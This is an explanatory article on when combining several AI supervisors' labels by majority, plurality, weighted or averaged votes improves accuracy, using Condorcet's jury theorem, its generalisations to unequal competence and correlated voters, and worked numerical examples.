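# Jury theorems and ensemble diversity: when combining AI supervisors improves their labels

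## AI supervisors, labels and ways of combining them

An AI supervisor is a model that judges another model's answers. Its judgment is called a label, and can be "correct" or "incorrect", a class, a preference between two answers, or a score. Developers use labels to train and evaluate models and to decide which answers reach a user. Because supervisors make mistakes, a developer may have several of them judge the same answer and combine their labels, hoping that the combined label will be right more often than a single supervisor's. Two bodies of theory help explain when this works. Jury theorems give the probability that a group's vote is right under explicit assumptions about the voters. The theory of ensemble diversity, which comes from machine learning, splits the error of a combined prediction into parts, one of which depends on how much the members' predictions differ. In both, the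 benefit of combining labels depends a good deal on whether the supervisors make the same mistakes, and language models trained on much the same text may well do so.

### A model that marks solutions

In the simplest case, one language model checks another's work. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) studied this arrangement with 37 models and nine sets of problems, including mathematics questions, Sudoku puzzles and tests of factual knowledge. One model, the solver, produces a solution, and another, the verifier, reads the problem and the solver's answer, writes out its reasoning and ends with "correct" or "incorrect". The verifier is the supervisor, and its verdict is the label. Every problem had a known answer or a rule for checking one, so the researchers could check whether the labels were right.

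A supervisor of this kind can accept a wrong solution or reject a right one, and its accuracy doesn't distinguish between these errors. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right. A supervisor that accepts all 100 has an accuracy of 70% but is useless. Another that accepts 49 of the 70 right solutions and 9 of the 30 wrong ones is also 70% accurate, but about 84% of the solutions it accepts (49 of 58) are right. Lu and colleagues subtract the solver's own accuracy from this share and call the difference the verifier gain. The gain is zero for the first supervisor and about 14 points for the second. It matters in practice because a developer can let the solver try again until the supervisor accepts. If the same rates held on every problem and the solver could try without limit, about 84% of the accepted answers would be right. In the actual experiments, the solver had up to ten attempts, and the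 last one stood if the verifier had accepted none.

A supervisor is weak if it often errs on the task, typically because it is less capable than the model it judges. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) covers two kinds: ordinary language models instructed to act as judges, and reward models, which output a numerical rating of a response's quality. Both give noisy scores and let many wrong answers through. Better checks exist only for some tasks. Lean, a language for formal proofs, lets a computer check a proof, but most questions do not come as formal proofs. Human experts are slow and expensive, and they also make mistakes.

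Using several weak supervisors can improve labels because they may err on different questions, so the ones that are right can outvote the one that is wrong. It also helps because the developer often cannot tell which supervisor to trust. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that success rates among 33 judges and reward models could differ by as much as 37.5 points. Picking out the good ones takes correct labels, which the developer has few of. Any single judge may also have a quirk that nobody has noticed. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) describes a fairly typical precaution. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, received the question, the reference answer and the answer under test, and replied "yes" or "no". Two more judges, from other model families and of other sizes, then checked part of the same material in case the first judge's errors were systematic.

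### What the labels are for

In training, a label can be the target that a model learns to reproduce or the reward for an answer it gave. In the *EnsemW2S* (2025) experiments, for example, several weak models jointly label data and a stronger model learns from those labels, a procedure known as weak-to-strong training. Evaluation combines labels into a score for a model or a ranking of several. The third use is approval, where the label determines what happens to one particular answer. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) gives a rule for accepting an answer, rejecting it or calling a stronger, more resource-intensive check, based on a lightweight verifier's score.

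How much a supervisor's errors matter depends on how its labels are used. If a supervisor wrongly fails as many answers as it wrongly passes, the errors roughly cancel in a model's overall score over ten thousand answers. An evaluator who uses only that score may accept them, but someone who must approve a single medical answer needs the label on that answer to be correct.

A system can use several supervisors without combining their verdicts. The method in *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026) keeps a pool of weak verifiers that differ in price and quality. It chooses one to check each response based on the verifiers' past performance, with separate limits on wrong acceptances and wrong rejections. A panel, by contrast, is a set of supervisors that all judge the same question separately, with a rule that combines their verdicts into a single label.

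### Rules of combination

Under **majority** rule, the label with more than half the votes wins. The rule suits questions with two possible labels, and an odd number of supervisors rules out ties.

With three or more labels there may be no majority, and the usual rule is **plurality**, under which the label with the most votes wins. Suppose nine supervisors judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If they split four, three and two, the label with four votes wins although five supervisors chose other labels. Ties can occur even with an odd panel. Kohli (2026) ran a nine-model panel on this task in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Roughly 1% of questions or fewer were tied, and Kohli broke the ties by a fixed arbitrary rule.

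A **weighted vote** gives some supervisors more say. On a two-way question, code each vote v as +1 or −1, give supervisor i the weight wᵢ, and take the sign of

w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ.

A weighted vote with equal weights is majority rule. A weight of zero removes a supervisor, so choosing the best three members of a panel and ignoring the rest is also a weighted vote. With weights of 3, 1 and 1, the first supervisor always decides, because the other two together cannot outvote it.

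When supervisors return numbers, a panel can use an **averaged score**, which is the mean of its members' scores, possibly weighted. A threshold turns this into a yes or no if one is needed. Averaging and voting can give different results. Suppose three supervisors give a solution the scores 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4, where anything above 0.5 means "correct". A majority vote rejects the solution two to one, but the mean is 0.57, so averaging accepts it. Averaging lets one confident supervisor outweigh two doubtful ones, which helps if its 0.9 is reliable and hurts if it gives 0.9 to nearly everything. Different supervisors may also use different scales. Saad-Falcon and colleagues therefore normalised the scores and turned them into yes-or-no votes before estimating weights, which discarded information about how strongly each supervisor leaned.

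Votes can also be averaged. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) used the majority label of 32 models to make decisions and the raw vote frequencies to estimate how human opinion divides. If 20 of the 32 models choose a label, the decision is that label, and the estimate is that 62.5% of people would choose it. A panel that does well at one of these tasks might do badly at the other.

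### Accuracy and error correlation

The examples from here on use supervisors that are each right on 70% of questions with two possible answers. This 70% is a supervisor's competence, its probability of being right, averaged over questions. Its competence on a particular question can differ from this average. A supervisor could have a 70% chance of being right on every question, or it could be almost certain to get the easy ones right and do worse than a coin flip on the rest.

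Nor does the figure reveal how two such supervisors' mistakes relate. For that one needs a count of the questions on which both are right, only one is right, or neither is. Suppose supervisors A and B judge 100 questions with this outcome:

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| **A wrong** | 14 | 16 | 30 |
| **Total** | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Each accuracy can be read off the margins: 70 out of 100. The error correlation comes from the four inner cells. Code each supervisor's result on a question as 1 for wrong and 0 for right, and take the ordinary correlation of the two columns of numbers. For data of this kind the correlation reduces to a formula that Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, give in terms of the table. Multiply the two cells where A and B fare alike, subtract the product of the two cells where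 they differ, and divide by the square root of the product of the four marginal totals:

ρ = (56 × 16 − 14 × 14) / √(70 × 30 × 70 × 30) = (896 − 196) / 2100 = 1/3.

Coding right as 1 and wrong as 0 gives the same value. B is wrong on 30% of all questions, but on 53% of the questions A got wrong (16 of 30).

If the supervisors were independent, knowing that A was right would not help predict whether B was right, and both would be wrong on 30% of 30% of the questions, or 9. The cells would then be 49, 21, 21 and 9, and the formula would give a correlation of 0. Two copies of one supervisor would give cells of 70, 0, 0 and 30, and a correlation of 1. The lowest correlation any pair can have at this accuracy is −0.43, which occurs when A and B never err on the same question and the cells are 40, 30, 30 and 0.

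Error correlation is easy to confuse with agreement. A and B give the same label on 72 of the 100 questions, but independent supervisors with the same accuracy would still agree on 58. Most of the agreement comes from both being right.

For a larger panel, the measure is the mean correlation over all pairs, of which nine supervisors have 36. Kohli computed this mean on 1,000 questions per dataset, counting a judge as wrong when it disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators. Where that majority is mistaken, good judges will be counted as wrong together, and the correlation will come out too high. This coding also ignores which wrong label a supervisor chose. A two-way question has only one wrong label, but with three labels, two supervisors can both be wrong and still disagree. Li and colleagues preserve this distinction by comparing each judge's label with the full distribution of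 human labels.

### Better than what?

Whether a panel of supervisors "works" depends on the benchmark it is compared with. Suppose three supervisors are right on 80, 70 and 60 of 100 questions, and their majority is right on 74. The panel beats its average member by four questions but loses to its best member by six, so by that second comparison the money spent on the other two is wasted. The panel also does worse than it would if its members' votes were independent. In that case, the chance that all three are right would be 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.336 and the chance that exactly two are right would be 0.452, so the majority would be right on about 79 questions.

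The average member is the fair comparison for a developer who would otherwise have picked a supervisor blindly. For a developer with enough correct labels to identify the best supervisor, the better comparison is with that one, preferably on fresh questions, because luck accounts for some of the top scorer's lead on any given set. Nobody can obtain independent versions of the same supervisors, but the panel's shortfall against independent votes measures how much accuracy it loses to shared errors.

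All supervisors tend to do worse on hard questions, and this alone makes their errors correlate. To allow for this in his benchmark, Kohli sorted the questions into three groups by how much the human annotators disagreed, estimated how often each judge gave each label within a group, and then simulated the nine votes separately, 10,000 times per question. His benchmark therefore assumes only conditional independence, meaning that the votes are independent once the true label and rough difficulty are held fixed. How much of the correlation this removes depends on how well human disagreement matches difficulty for a model.

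If every supervisor is right 70% of the time, the average supervisor is as good as the best one, so two of the three comparisons are the same. Supervisors in real panels are seldom equally accurate. When the labels are used to train another model, there are more benchmarks to consider. The trained model might beat the combined labels it learned from, beat the best single supervisor, or match a model trained on correct labels. Li and Cai (2026) show in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that none of these results implies another.

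### Where the two theories came from

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet published the first jury theorem, showing that a majority vote among independent voters, each more often right than wrong, becomes more reliable as the number of voters grows. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), the result was largely forgotten after his death until Duncan Black rediscovered his work in 1958, and the name "Condorcet Jury Theorem" seems to date from a 1975 paper by Bernard Grofman. Black himself doubted that elections have an independent standard of correctness. His doubt has little force when an AI supervisor marks an arithmetic answer, but more when it judges which of two essays is better. The theory of ensemble diversity grew out of work on neural networks. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, trace it to Hansen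 and Salamon, who in 1990 proposed training several networks on different parts of the data. A workshop in December 1993 gave the subject a whole session. Soon afterwards Krogh and Vedelsby, in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived the ambiguity decomposition, an equation that links the squared error of an averaged prediction to the members' own errors and the spread among them. Jury theorems usually fix the voting rule and vary the number of voters, whereas this equation accounts for the error of a given set of predictors of any size.

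## Condorcet's jury theorem

In its modern form, the theorem concerns an odd number n of voters who decide a question by majority rule. It has four premises:

- The question has two possible answers, exactly one of which is correct.
- Every voter has the same competence p, and p is above one half.
- The voters are independent, so whether one is right has no bearing on whether another is.
- The voters are sincere: each votes for the answer that he or she thinks is correct.

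The theorem draws two conclusions about Pₙ, the probability that the majority of n voters is right. The first, growing reliability, is that Pₙ rises whenever two more voters join. The second, certainty in the limit, is that Pₙ approaches 1 as n increases without limit. Some papers give a weaker version of the first conclusion. *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (Kaniovski, 2008) states only that any jury of odd size is more likely to be right than a single juror. When supervisors mark solutions, they are the voters, and the two answers are "correct" and "incorrect".

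### The formula and some values

Let q = 1 − p be the chance that a voter is wrong. Any particular pattern with h right votes and n − h wrong ones has probability pʰqⁿ⁻ʰ, because independent probabilities multiply. There are C(n, h) such patterns, where C(n, h) is the number of ways to choose h voters out of n. The majority is right when h is at least (n + 1)/2, so

Pₙ = Σ C(n, h) pʰ qⁿ⁻ʰ, summed over h from (n + 1)/2 to n.

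Three supervisors with p = 0.7 are all right with probability 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.49 × 0.3 = 0.441. Their majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. The formula gives these values for larger panels and other levels of competence:

| Competence | 1 voter | 3 voters | 5 voters | 9 voters | 25 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.7** | 0.700 | 0.784 | 0.837 | 0.901 | 0.983 |
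| **0.6** | 0.600 | 0.648 | 0.683 | 0.733 | 0.846 |
| **0.3** | 0.300 | 0.216 | 0.163 | 0.099 | 0.017 |

Accuracy rises more slowly as the panel grows. At p = 0.7, going from one supervisor to three adds 8.4 percentage points, and going from nine to 25 adds about the same. Growth is also very slow when competence is barely above one half. List and Goodin (2001) calculated in *Epistemic Democracy* that at p = 0.51, a majority of 51 voters is right only 55.7% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 voters 73.7%. A developer who wants to make up for poor supervisors by adding more needs a great many, and all of them must be independent.

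### Why both conclusions hold

To prove the first conclusion, suppose that n = 2k + 1 voters have voted and two more arrive. The two newcomers can change the result only if the majority, whether right or wrong, leads by one vote and both vote against it.

The two new voters correct a wrong majority if k of the first n voters were right, k + 1 were wrong, and both new voters are right. This has probability C(n, k) pᵏqᵏ⁺¹ × p².

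Two added supervisors change the majority from right to wrong if k + 1 of the first n were right, k were wrong, and both added supervisors are wrong. This has probability C(n, k) pᵏ⁺¹qᵏ × q².

Subtracting the second from the first gives the gain:

Pₙ₊₂ − Pₙ = C(n, k) (pq)ᵏ⁺¹ (p − q).

Every factor but the last is positive, so the panel improves exactly when p exceeds q, which means p is above one half. The gain from one voter to three at p = 0.7 is 1 × 0.21 × 0.4 = 0.084, as in the table. Voters have to join in pairs because one extra voter can at most turn a one-vote majority into a tie. If a coin flip decides ties, adding a fourteenth supervisor to a panel of thirteen does not change its accuracy.

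The second conclusion follows from the law of large numbers. The share of right votes is an average of n independent results, each 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Its mean is p and its variance is pq/n, so it concentrates around p as n grows. The majority fails only if the share is below one half, and therefore differs from p by more than p − ½. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability of this is at most pq/(n(p − ½)²), which goes to zero as n grows and so proves the result. The bound is loose. When p = 0.7 it equals 5.25/n, which is 21% for 25 voters, while the true failure rate is 1.7%.

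Both arguments give the opposite result when p is below one half. The difference p − q is then negative, so every added pair makes the panel worse. As the panel grows, the share of right votes still settles near p, but p is less than half, so the majority becomes almost certainly wrong. Nine supervisors that are each right 30% of the time reach a right majority on only about 10% of questions. If p is exactly one half, the panel is right half the time whatever its size.

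The conclusion that a majority's accuracy approaches certainty as the jury grows is the less believable of the two, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests treating it as an argument against the theorem's premises. When the evidence available to a jury is inconclusive, no number of jurors can make the verdict certain. The same would apply to a thousand models reading one ambiguous solution.

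### Supervisors of unequal competence

*Proving a Distribution-Free Generalization of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Owen, Grofman and Feld, 1989) replaced the premise of equal competence with a condition on average competence. If the voters are independent, the majority's reliability still approaches 1 when their average competence is above one half, and it approaches 0 when the average is below one half. The law of large numbers explains this too, since the share of right votes settles near the average competence.

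This version loses growing reliability. Suppose a supervisor with a competence of 0.9 is joined by two with a competence of 0.6. The majority is right if the strong supervisor is right and at least one of the others agrees, or if the strong one is wrong and both others are right:

0.9 × (1 − 0.4²) + 0.1 × 0.6² = 0.756 + 0.036 = 0.792.

The additions have cost nearly eleven points. A large enough crowd would eventually win these back. List and Goodin put a majority of 51 voters with a competence of 0.6 at 92.6%, and swapping one of them for the 0.9 supervisor can only help. But a developer who has one good supervisor and money for two weak ones gets no comfort from this. (Giving the votes unequal weights is a better remedy, which a later section takes up.)

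The majority's accuracy of 79.2% is higher than the three supervisors' average of 0.7, and slightly higher than the 78.4% that three equal supervisors at 0.7 would achieve. The calculations of Owen and colleagues imply that, for three independent supervisors with any given average above 0.625, the majority is least accurate when all three are equally competent. So a developer who knows only that three independent supervisors average 0.7 can count on a majority accuracy of at least 78.4%.

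When average competence is only slightly above one half, a small panel's majority can be wrong more often than right. Owen and colleagues give the example of three voters with competences of 1, 0.28 and 0.28. Their average is 0.52, but their majority is right only 48.2% of the time, because it fails whenever both weak voters are wrong, which happens 51.8% of the time (0.72²). Once the average exceeds about 0.529, any panel with an odd number of members, three or more, is right more often than not, and this threshold falls towards one half as the panel grows. At an average of exactly one half, a very large panel can be right anywhere from 39% to 61% of the time, depending on how competence is distributed.

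The panel's average competence must also stay well above one half as the panel grows. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the panel's reliability can fall to one half if each new member is less competent than the last and their competence falls towards one half fast enough. *When is Condorcet's Jury Theorem valid?* (Berend and Paroush, 1998) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for the theorem to hold when voters are independent but differ in competence.

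Reliability again grows with group size if the members are drawn at random. Kaniovski cites a 2005 result by Berend and Sapir that adding a random juror to a randomly chosen group never lowers the group's expected competence when the larger group has an odd number of members and everyone is competent. In the example above, one supervisor picked at random is right 70% of the time on average, while all three together are right 79.2% of the time.

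### More than two labels

With three or more labels, a large panel can be almost certain to choose the correct one even if each voter's competence is below one half. List and Goodin proved this for plurality rule, assuming that voters are independent and all have the same probabilities of choosing each option. Each voter need only be more likely to choose the correct option than any particular wrong one. The correct option is then more likely than any other to win, and its probability of winning approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. With five options and wrong votes spread evenly, any competence above 20% is enough.

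Under the first of these conclusions, the correct option is more likely to win than any other, but its chance of winning can still be below one half. With eleven voters, each having a probability of 0.4 of choosing the correct option and 0.35 and 0.25 of choosing the other two, the correct option wins outright only 41% of the time. The proof also does not cover growing reliability, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers only as a conjecture for this case.

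Extra options help because they split the wrong votes. If 51 voters are each right 51% of the time and there is only one wrong option, the correct option leads by about one vote on average. Chance typically moves that lead by about seven votes either way, so the correct option wins just 55.7% of the time. If the voters are equally accurate but their errors are split between two wrong options, at 25% and 24%, the correct option still averages about 26 votes while the more popular wrong option averages about 13. The correct option then wins 97.2% of the time.

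Supervisors that return only "correct" or "incorrect" cannot benefit from scattered errors, since all their errors on a given item fall on the same label. A panel that chooses among several classes or candidate answers can benefit, provided its errors are spread over different wrong options. If 40% of votes go to the right class and 45% to one wrong class, the panel becomes more likely to choose the wrong class as it grows.

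### What the margin says

Pₙ is the reliability of a panel before it votes. Once the votes are in, their split is further evidence. Suppose h supervisors call a solution correct and k call it incorrect. If the solution really is correct, the probability of this set of votes is pʰqᵏ, and if it is incorrect, the probability is qʰpᵏ. The ratio of the two is

(p/q)ʰ⁻ᵏ.

Only the difference h − k matters. *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin* (List, 2004) illustrates this surprising result by comparing a jury that convicts by 12 votes to 0 with one that convicts by 507 to 493. If all jurors are equally competent and independent, the second verdict is more trustworthy, because its margin is 14 votes rather than 12.

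When p = 0.7, each vote in the majority's margin multiplies the odds that the majority is right by 7/3. An 8–6 split therefore gives odds of (7/3)² = 49/9, or about 5.4 to 1. That is a probability of 84.5%, the same as for a 2–0 vote. Before the vote, the panel of fourteen had a 93.8% chance of choosing the right label, with a coin flip deciding ties. A narrow split is a good reason to trust the panel less on that question, though the majority label is still more likely to be right than wrong.

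The 84.5% is an average over both labels. The probability that a particular label is right also depends on the prior odds, which Condorcet's formula left out. List added them using Bayes's theorem, multiplying the odds that the label was right before anyone voted by the ratio above. If the solver gets 70% of its problems right, an 8–6 vote for "correct" is right about 93% of the time, while an 8–6 vote for "incorrect" is right only 70% of the time.

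A panel that votes on whether to approve an answer can use the margin as its threshold. With even prior odds and p = 0.7, a margin of six votes is enough for 99% confidence, whether the vote is 6–0 or 53–47. Many committees instead require a fixed proportion, such as 75%. List showed that a fixed proportion can fail badly in a large group. About 70% of these supervisors will accept a correct answer, so a large panel that requires 75% will reject nearly all correct answers.

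All this assumes that a supervisor recognises right and wrong solutions equally well. Many do not, and then the margin alone can mislead. Suppose each of fourteen supervisors accepts 90% of right solutions but rejects only 60% of wrong ones. On average, a right solution would get between twelve and thirteen acceptances, and a wrong one between five and six, so eight acceptances are much more likely for a wrong solution. The likelihood ratio of right to wrong is (0.9/0.4)⁸ × (0.1/0.6)⁶, or about 0.014, so an 8–6 vote for "correct" is evidence of about 71 to 1 against the solution. A 2–0 vote from the same kind of supervisors has the same margin but favours the solution by about 5 to 1.

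Lopsided errors like these also show why the theorem needs sincere voters. Suppose a panel has nine jurors with these error rates, all of whom want the panel to be right. One juror thinks the solution is correct, but knows that a single vote matters only if the other eight split 4–4. Counting the juror's own opinion, the panel would then have five opinions for "correct" and four for "incorrect", which with these error rates is evidence of about 22 to 1 that the solution is wrong. With even prior odds, the juror should vote "incorrect" against his or her own judgment. Austen-Smith and Banks (1996), in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, found that sincere voting by everyone is not a Nash equilibrium in their model even though all the voters share the same aim, so at least one voter could do better by voting differently while the rest stayed sincere. The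 problem hardly arises for a supervisor that is asked only for its own verdict and knows nothing of the panel.

### Disagreement in a good panel

A developer who sees supervisors disagree may suspect that something is wrong with them. In a large panel of the kind Condorcet described, however, disagreement is almost guaranteed. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculated how often a person who consults several AI models will see a split, which they define as at least two votes on each side. For n ≥ 4 independent advisers of equal competence, the probability is

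1 − qⁿ⁻¹(np + q) − pⁿ⁻¹(nq + p).

The two subtracted terms are the chances that at most one adviser is right and that at most one is wrong. Both approach zero as n grows, so a split becomes nearly certain unless the advisers are perfect. With twenty advisers at p = 0.9, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, yet the user sees a split on about 61% of questions.

Reliability and visible disagreement thus both approach 1, and competence determines which does so faster. The chance of no split shrinks roughly like pⁿ, the probability that everyone is right, while the chance of a wrong majority shrinks roughly like (2√(pq))ⁿ. These rates are equal when p = 4q, or p = 0.8. A right majority is always more likely than a split when competence is at least 0.8, but below that a split eventually becomes more likely as advisers are added. At p = 0.7 this first happens with fourteen advisers,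 when the probability of a split is 95.3% and that of a right majority is 93.8%.

The crossing point itself matters little, because the two events overlap (most splits come with a right majority) and adding advisers beyond it still makes the majority more likely to be right. Sasahara and colleagues propose it as a reference for deciding how to present a panel's verdicts to people, but they ran no experiments on how people respond to splits. Their formula is more useful as a baseline. If fourteen supervisors with a competence of 0.7 split much less often than 95% of the time, then the supervisors are not equally competent, the questions are not equally hard, or the supervisors are not independent.

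Fourteen independent supervisors, each correct with probability p = 0.7, will all be wrong on about one in twenty million questions. When Sasahara and colleagues simulated panels with moderate dependence, all the supervisors were wrong on about one question in 2,000.

The formula needs the advisers' competence on each question, so an average competence of 0.7 does not guarantee the figures in this section. Sasahara and colleagues compare two sets of questions for a panel of fourteen. In one, every adviser has a 70% chance of being right on every question, and the majority is right 93.8% of the time. In the other, the chance is 89% on half the questions and 51% on the rest. The average is still 70%, and the advisers still vote independently on each question. But the majority is right only 76.5% of the time, because it is almost never wrong on the easy half but little better than a coin flip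 on the hard half.

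## What correlation between votes does to a majority

In the last example, the advisers vote independently on each question, but their errors still have a correlation of 0.17 across questions because half the questions are harder. Such a correlation most directly affects how much the share of correct votes varies from question to question.

### The variance of the share of right votes

Code each vote as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A vote with competence p has variance p(1−p), and two votes with correlation ρ have covariance ρp(1−p). The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus the covariances of all ordered pairs. A panel of n has n(n−1) such pairs, so the number of right votes has variance

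np(1−p) + n(n−1)ρp(1−p).

Dividing by n² gives the variance of the share of right votes:

p(1−p)(1+(n−1)ρ)/n.

If some pairs correlate more than others, ρ is the mean over all pairs. When ρ = 0, the variance of the share of correct votes is p(1−p)/n, which approaches zero as the panel grows. When ρ is positive, the variance never falls below ρp(1−p). The proof that a majority becomes certain to be correct as the panel grows relies on the variance approaching zero, so it fails when ρ is positive.

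The share among m independent votes has variance p(1−p)/m. Setting the two variances equal gives

m = n/(1+(n−1)ρ),

which is the effective number of votes. As n grows it approaches 1/ρ but never reaches it. With ρ = 0.4 the ceiling is 2.5, and a panel gets close to it quickly:

| | 3 voters | 9 voters | 100 voters | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Effective number of votes** | 1.67 | 2.14 | 2.46 | 2.5 |
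| **Standard deviation of the share, p = 0.7** | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| **The same, with independent votes** | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0 |

Going from nine supervisors to 100 adds about a third of an effective vote. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) found the same pattern for numerical estimates, which differ from votes in a way that matters. It showed, with special attention to normally distributed errors, that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

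Negative correlation would make the effective number larger than n, but a large panel can't have much of it. The variance of the vote total cannot be negative, so the mean correlation must be at least −1/(n−1), which is −0.125 for nine supervisors. Kaniovski gives the extreme case of a two-way question, where three jurors cannot each contradict the other two.

### Leaders, urns and ceilings on correlation

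Several generalizations of Condorcet's theorem replace independence with a particular form of dependence. *Modelling dependence in simple and indirect majority systems* (Boland, Proschan and Tong, 1989) introduced two models. According to Kaniovski, either an opinion leader's vote or an outside factor, such as the quality of the evidence in court, shapes the voting.

In a simple version of the leader model, a modest correlation can remove the benefit of adding supervisors. Suppose the leader is right 70% of the time. Each follower copies the leader on 40% of questions, and otherwise votes independently and is right 70% of the time. A follower is right with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.82 when the leader is right, and 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 when the leader is wrong. The majority of a large panel therefore almost always matches the leader's vote, and its accuracy approaches 70%, no better than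 one supervisor's. The correlation between two followers in this example is 0.4² = 0.16.

If the followers copy on only 25% of questions, each is still right with probability 0.525 when the leader is wrong, so a large enough panel overrules the leader. As the panel grows, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% if the copying rate is below 2/7 (about 29%) and 70% if it is above.

Berg (1993), in *Condorcet's jury theorem, dependency among jurors*, modelled voting as draws from an urn, so that each juror's chance of being right depends on all earlier votes. Suppose the urn starts with two balls marked "right" and one marked "wrong". Each juror draws a ball, votes accordingly, and puts it back with another of the same kind before the next juror draws. Before the voting starts, every juror has a two-in-three chance of being right, and any two votes have a correlation of 1/4. Early wrong votes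 make later ones more likely, so the majority can stay wrong however many jurors vote. In the long run, the share of "right" balls settles at a random level, which is below x with probability x². That level is below one half a quarter of the time, so the majority's accuracy approaches 75%, compared with 70% for three jurors and 66.7% for one.

The urn model's probabilities can arise without contagion, so they can also describe a panel whose members do not see each other's votes. The urn's votes are exchangeable, meaning that reordering the jurors leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Bruno de Finetti proved that an endless sequence of exchangeable votes has the same probabilities as if a competence θ were first drawn at random for the question and every juror then voted independently, with probability θ of being right. In the urn model, θ is the long-run share of right balls. Votes alone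 therefore cannot show whether supervisors influenced each other or merely found the same questions hard.

Peleg and Zamir (2010), in *Extending the Condorcet Jury Theorem to a general dependent jury*, used de Finetti's theorem to determine when an exchangeable jury's majority becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows. The theorem treats votes as independent given θ, a random variable that sets each vote's probability of being right. The covariance between two votes equals the variance of θ, and the variance of the share of right votes approaches the same value. But the majority's accuracy approaches 1 only if θ exceeds one half with probability 1, and the variance of θ does not determine whether it does.

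The easy and hard questions in the last section satisfy this condition, because competence is 89% on the easy half and 51% on the hard half. The majority's accuracy approaches 100%, but very slowly, reaching 99% at about 10,000 advisers. The followers who copy the leader on 40% of questions do not satisfy it, since their competence is 42% whenever the leader is wrong, so the majority's accuracy approaches 70% instead. The limits differ even though average competence is 70% in both cases and the correlations are nearly the same, at 0.17 and 0.16.

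A different approach puts a limit on the correlation without saying where it comes from. According to Kaniovski, Krishna Ladha showed in 1992 that Condorcet's conclusions survive if the average correlation stays below a ceiling. A ceiling of this kind follows from the variance V of the share of right votes. By the one-sided form of Chebyshev's inequality, the majority is right with probability at least

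(p−½)² / ((p−½)² + V).

This is at least p, so that the panel is sure to do no worse than one of its members, whenever

ρ ≤ (n(p−½)²/p² − 1)/(n−1).

At p = 0.7, the ceiling on the average correlation is 0.043 for 25 supervisors and 0.072 for 100, and it never rises above 0.082. For twelve or fewer it is negative, so there is no guarantee for positively correlated supervisors. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and many panels with far higher correlations are still more accurate than their individual members. The bound also implies that the probability of a correct majority approaches 1 if the average correlation falls towards zero as the jury grows, although the panel with easy and hard questions reaches the same limit without that fall in correlation.

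*Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017) generalizes this last result. Its theorem covers many ways of combining votes, including plurality rule and averaging, and has three conditions. Each voter's expected vote must point to the true answer, which for a two-way question means that everyone is more often right than wrong by some minimum margin. The average variance of the votes must not grow too fast. The average covariance between voters must approach zero as their number grows, but individual voters may still correlate strongly. For example, if each voter correlates only with neighbours in a social network, it is enough that the average number of neighbours grows more slowly than the network.

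Whether a growing panel of models could meet the covariance condition depends on where the new members come from. Suppose 100 supervisors belong to four families of 25, with an error correlation of 0.4 within a family and none between families. The mean correlation is then 0.097, and the panel has 9.4 effective votes. Enlarging the four families can't raise that number above 10, but each new family of 25 adds about 2.4 effective votes, however many families there already are. If every new supervisor's errors correlate with everyone else's, for instance because they all judge from the same evidence, the average covariance does not approach zero and the theorem does not apply.

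### One correlation, several majorities

Even in a panel of three, the supervisors' accuracy and pairwise correlation do not determine the majority's accuracy. Suppose all three are right on 55% of questions and only one is right on each of the other 45%, split evenly among the three. Each supervisor is then right on 55 + 45/3 = 70% of questions. Any two are both right on 55%, so their correlation is (0.55 − 0.49)/0.21, or about 0.29. The majority is right on only 55% of questions, 15 percentage points below each supervisor.

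Now suppose all three are right on 40% of questions, exactly two on 45%, and none on 15%. Each is right on 40 + 30 = 70% of questions. Any two are both right on 40 + 15 = 55%, so the correlation is again 0.29. This time the majority is right on 85% of questions.

The two panels differ in how often all three are right together, which the pairwise figures leave open. Call that probability t. A given pair is right while the third member is wrong with probability 0.55 − t, and there are three such pairs, so the majority's accuracy is

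t + 3(0.55 − t) = 1.65 − 2t.

Probabilities can't be negative, so t must lie between 0.40 and 0.55, and the two examples are the best and worst cases. Kaniovski computes such bounds by linear programming. They can be wide even when the pairwise correlation is zero. At p = 0.75, three uncorrelated jurors can have a majority accuracy from 81.3% to 93.8%, while three fully independent jurors have 84.4%.

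The range of possible majority accuracy is even wider for larger panels. For nine supervisors with p = 0.7 and ρ = 0.4, the same approach gives a range from 49.8% to 90.2%. In the worst case, all nine are right on 49.8% of questions, the panel votes five to four for the wrong label on 45.4%, and all nine are wrong on 4.8%. In the best case, all nine are right on 44.8%, the panel votes five to four for the right label on 45.4%, and all nine are wrong on 9.8%. The panel has 2.14 effective votes in both cases.

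Determining the full distribution of votes also requires the correlations among triples, quadruples and larger groups. Nine supervisors have 502 correlations, only 36 of them between pairs, and estimating the rest accurately would take a lot of labelled data. Kaniovski's two theorems describe the results of two ways of filling in these missing correlations when the voters are equally competent and every pair is equally correlated.

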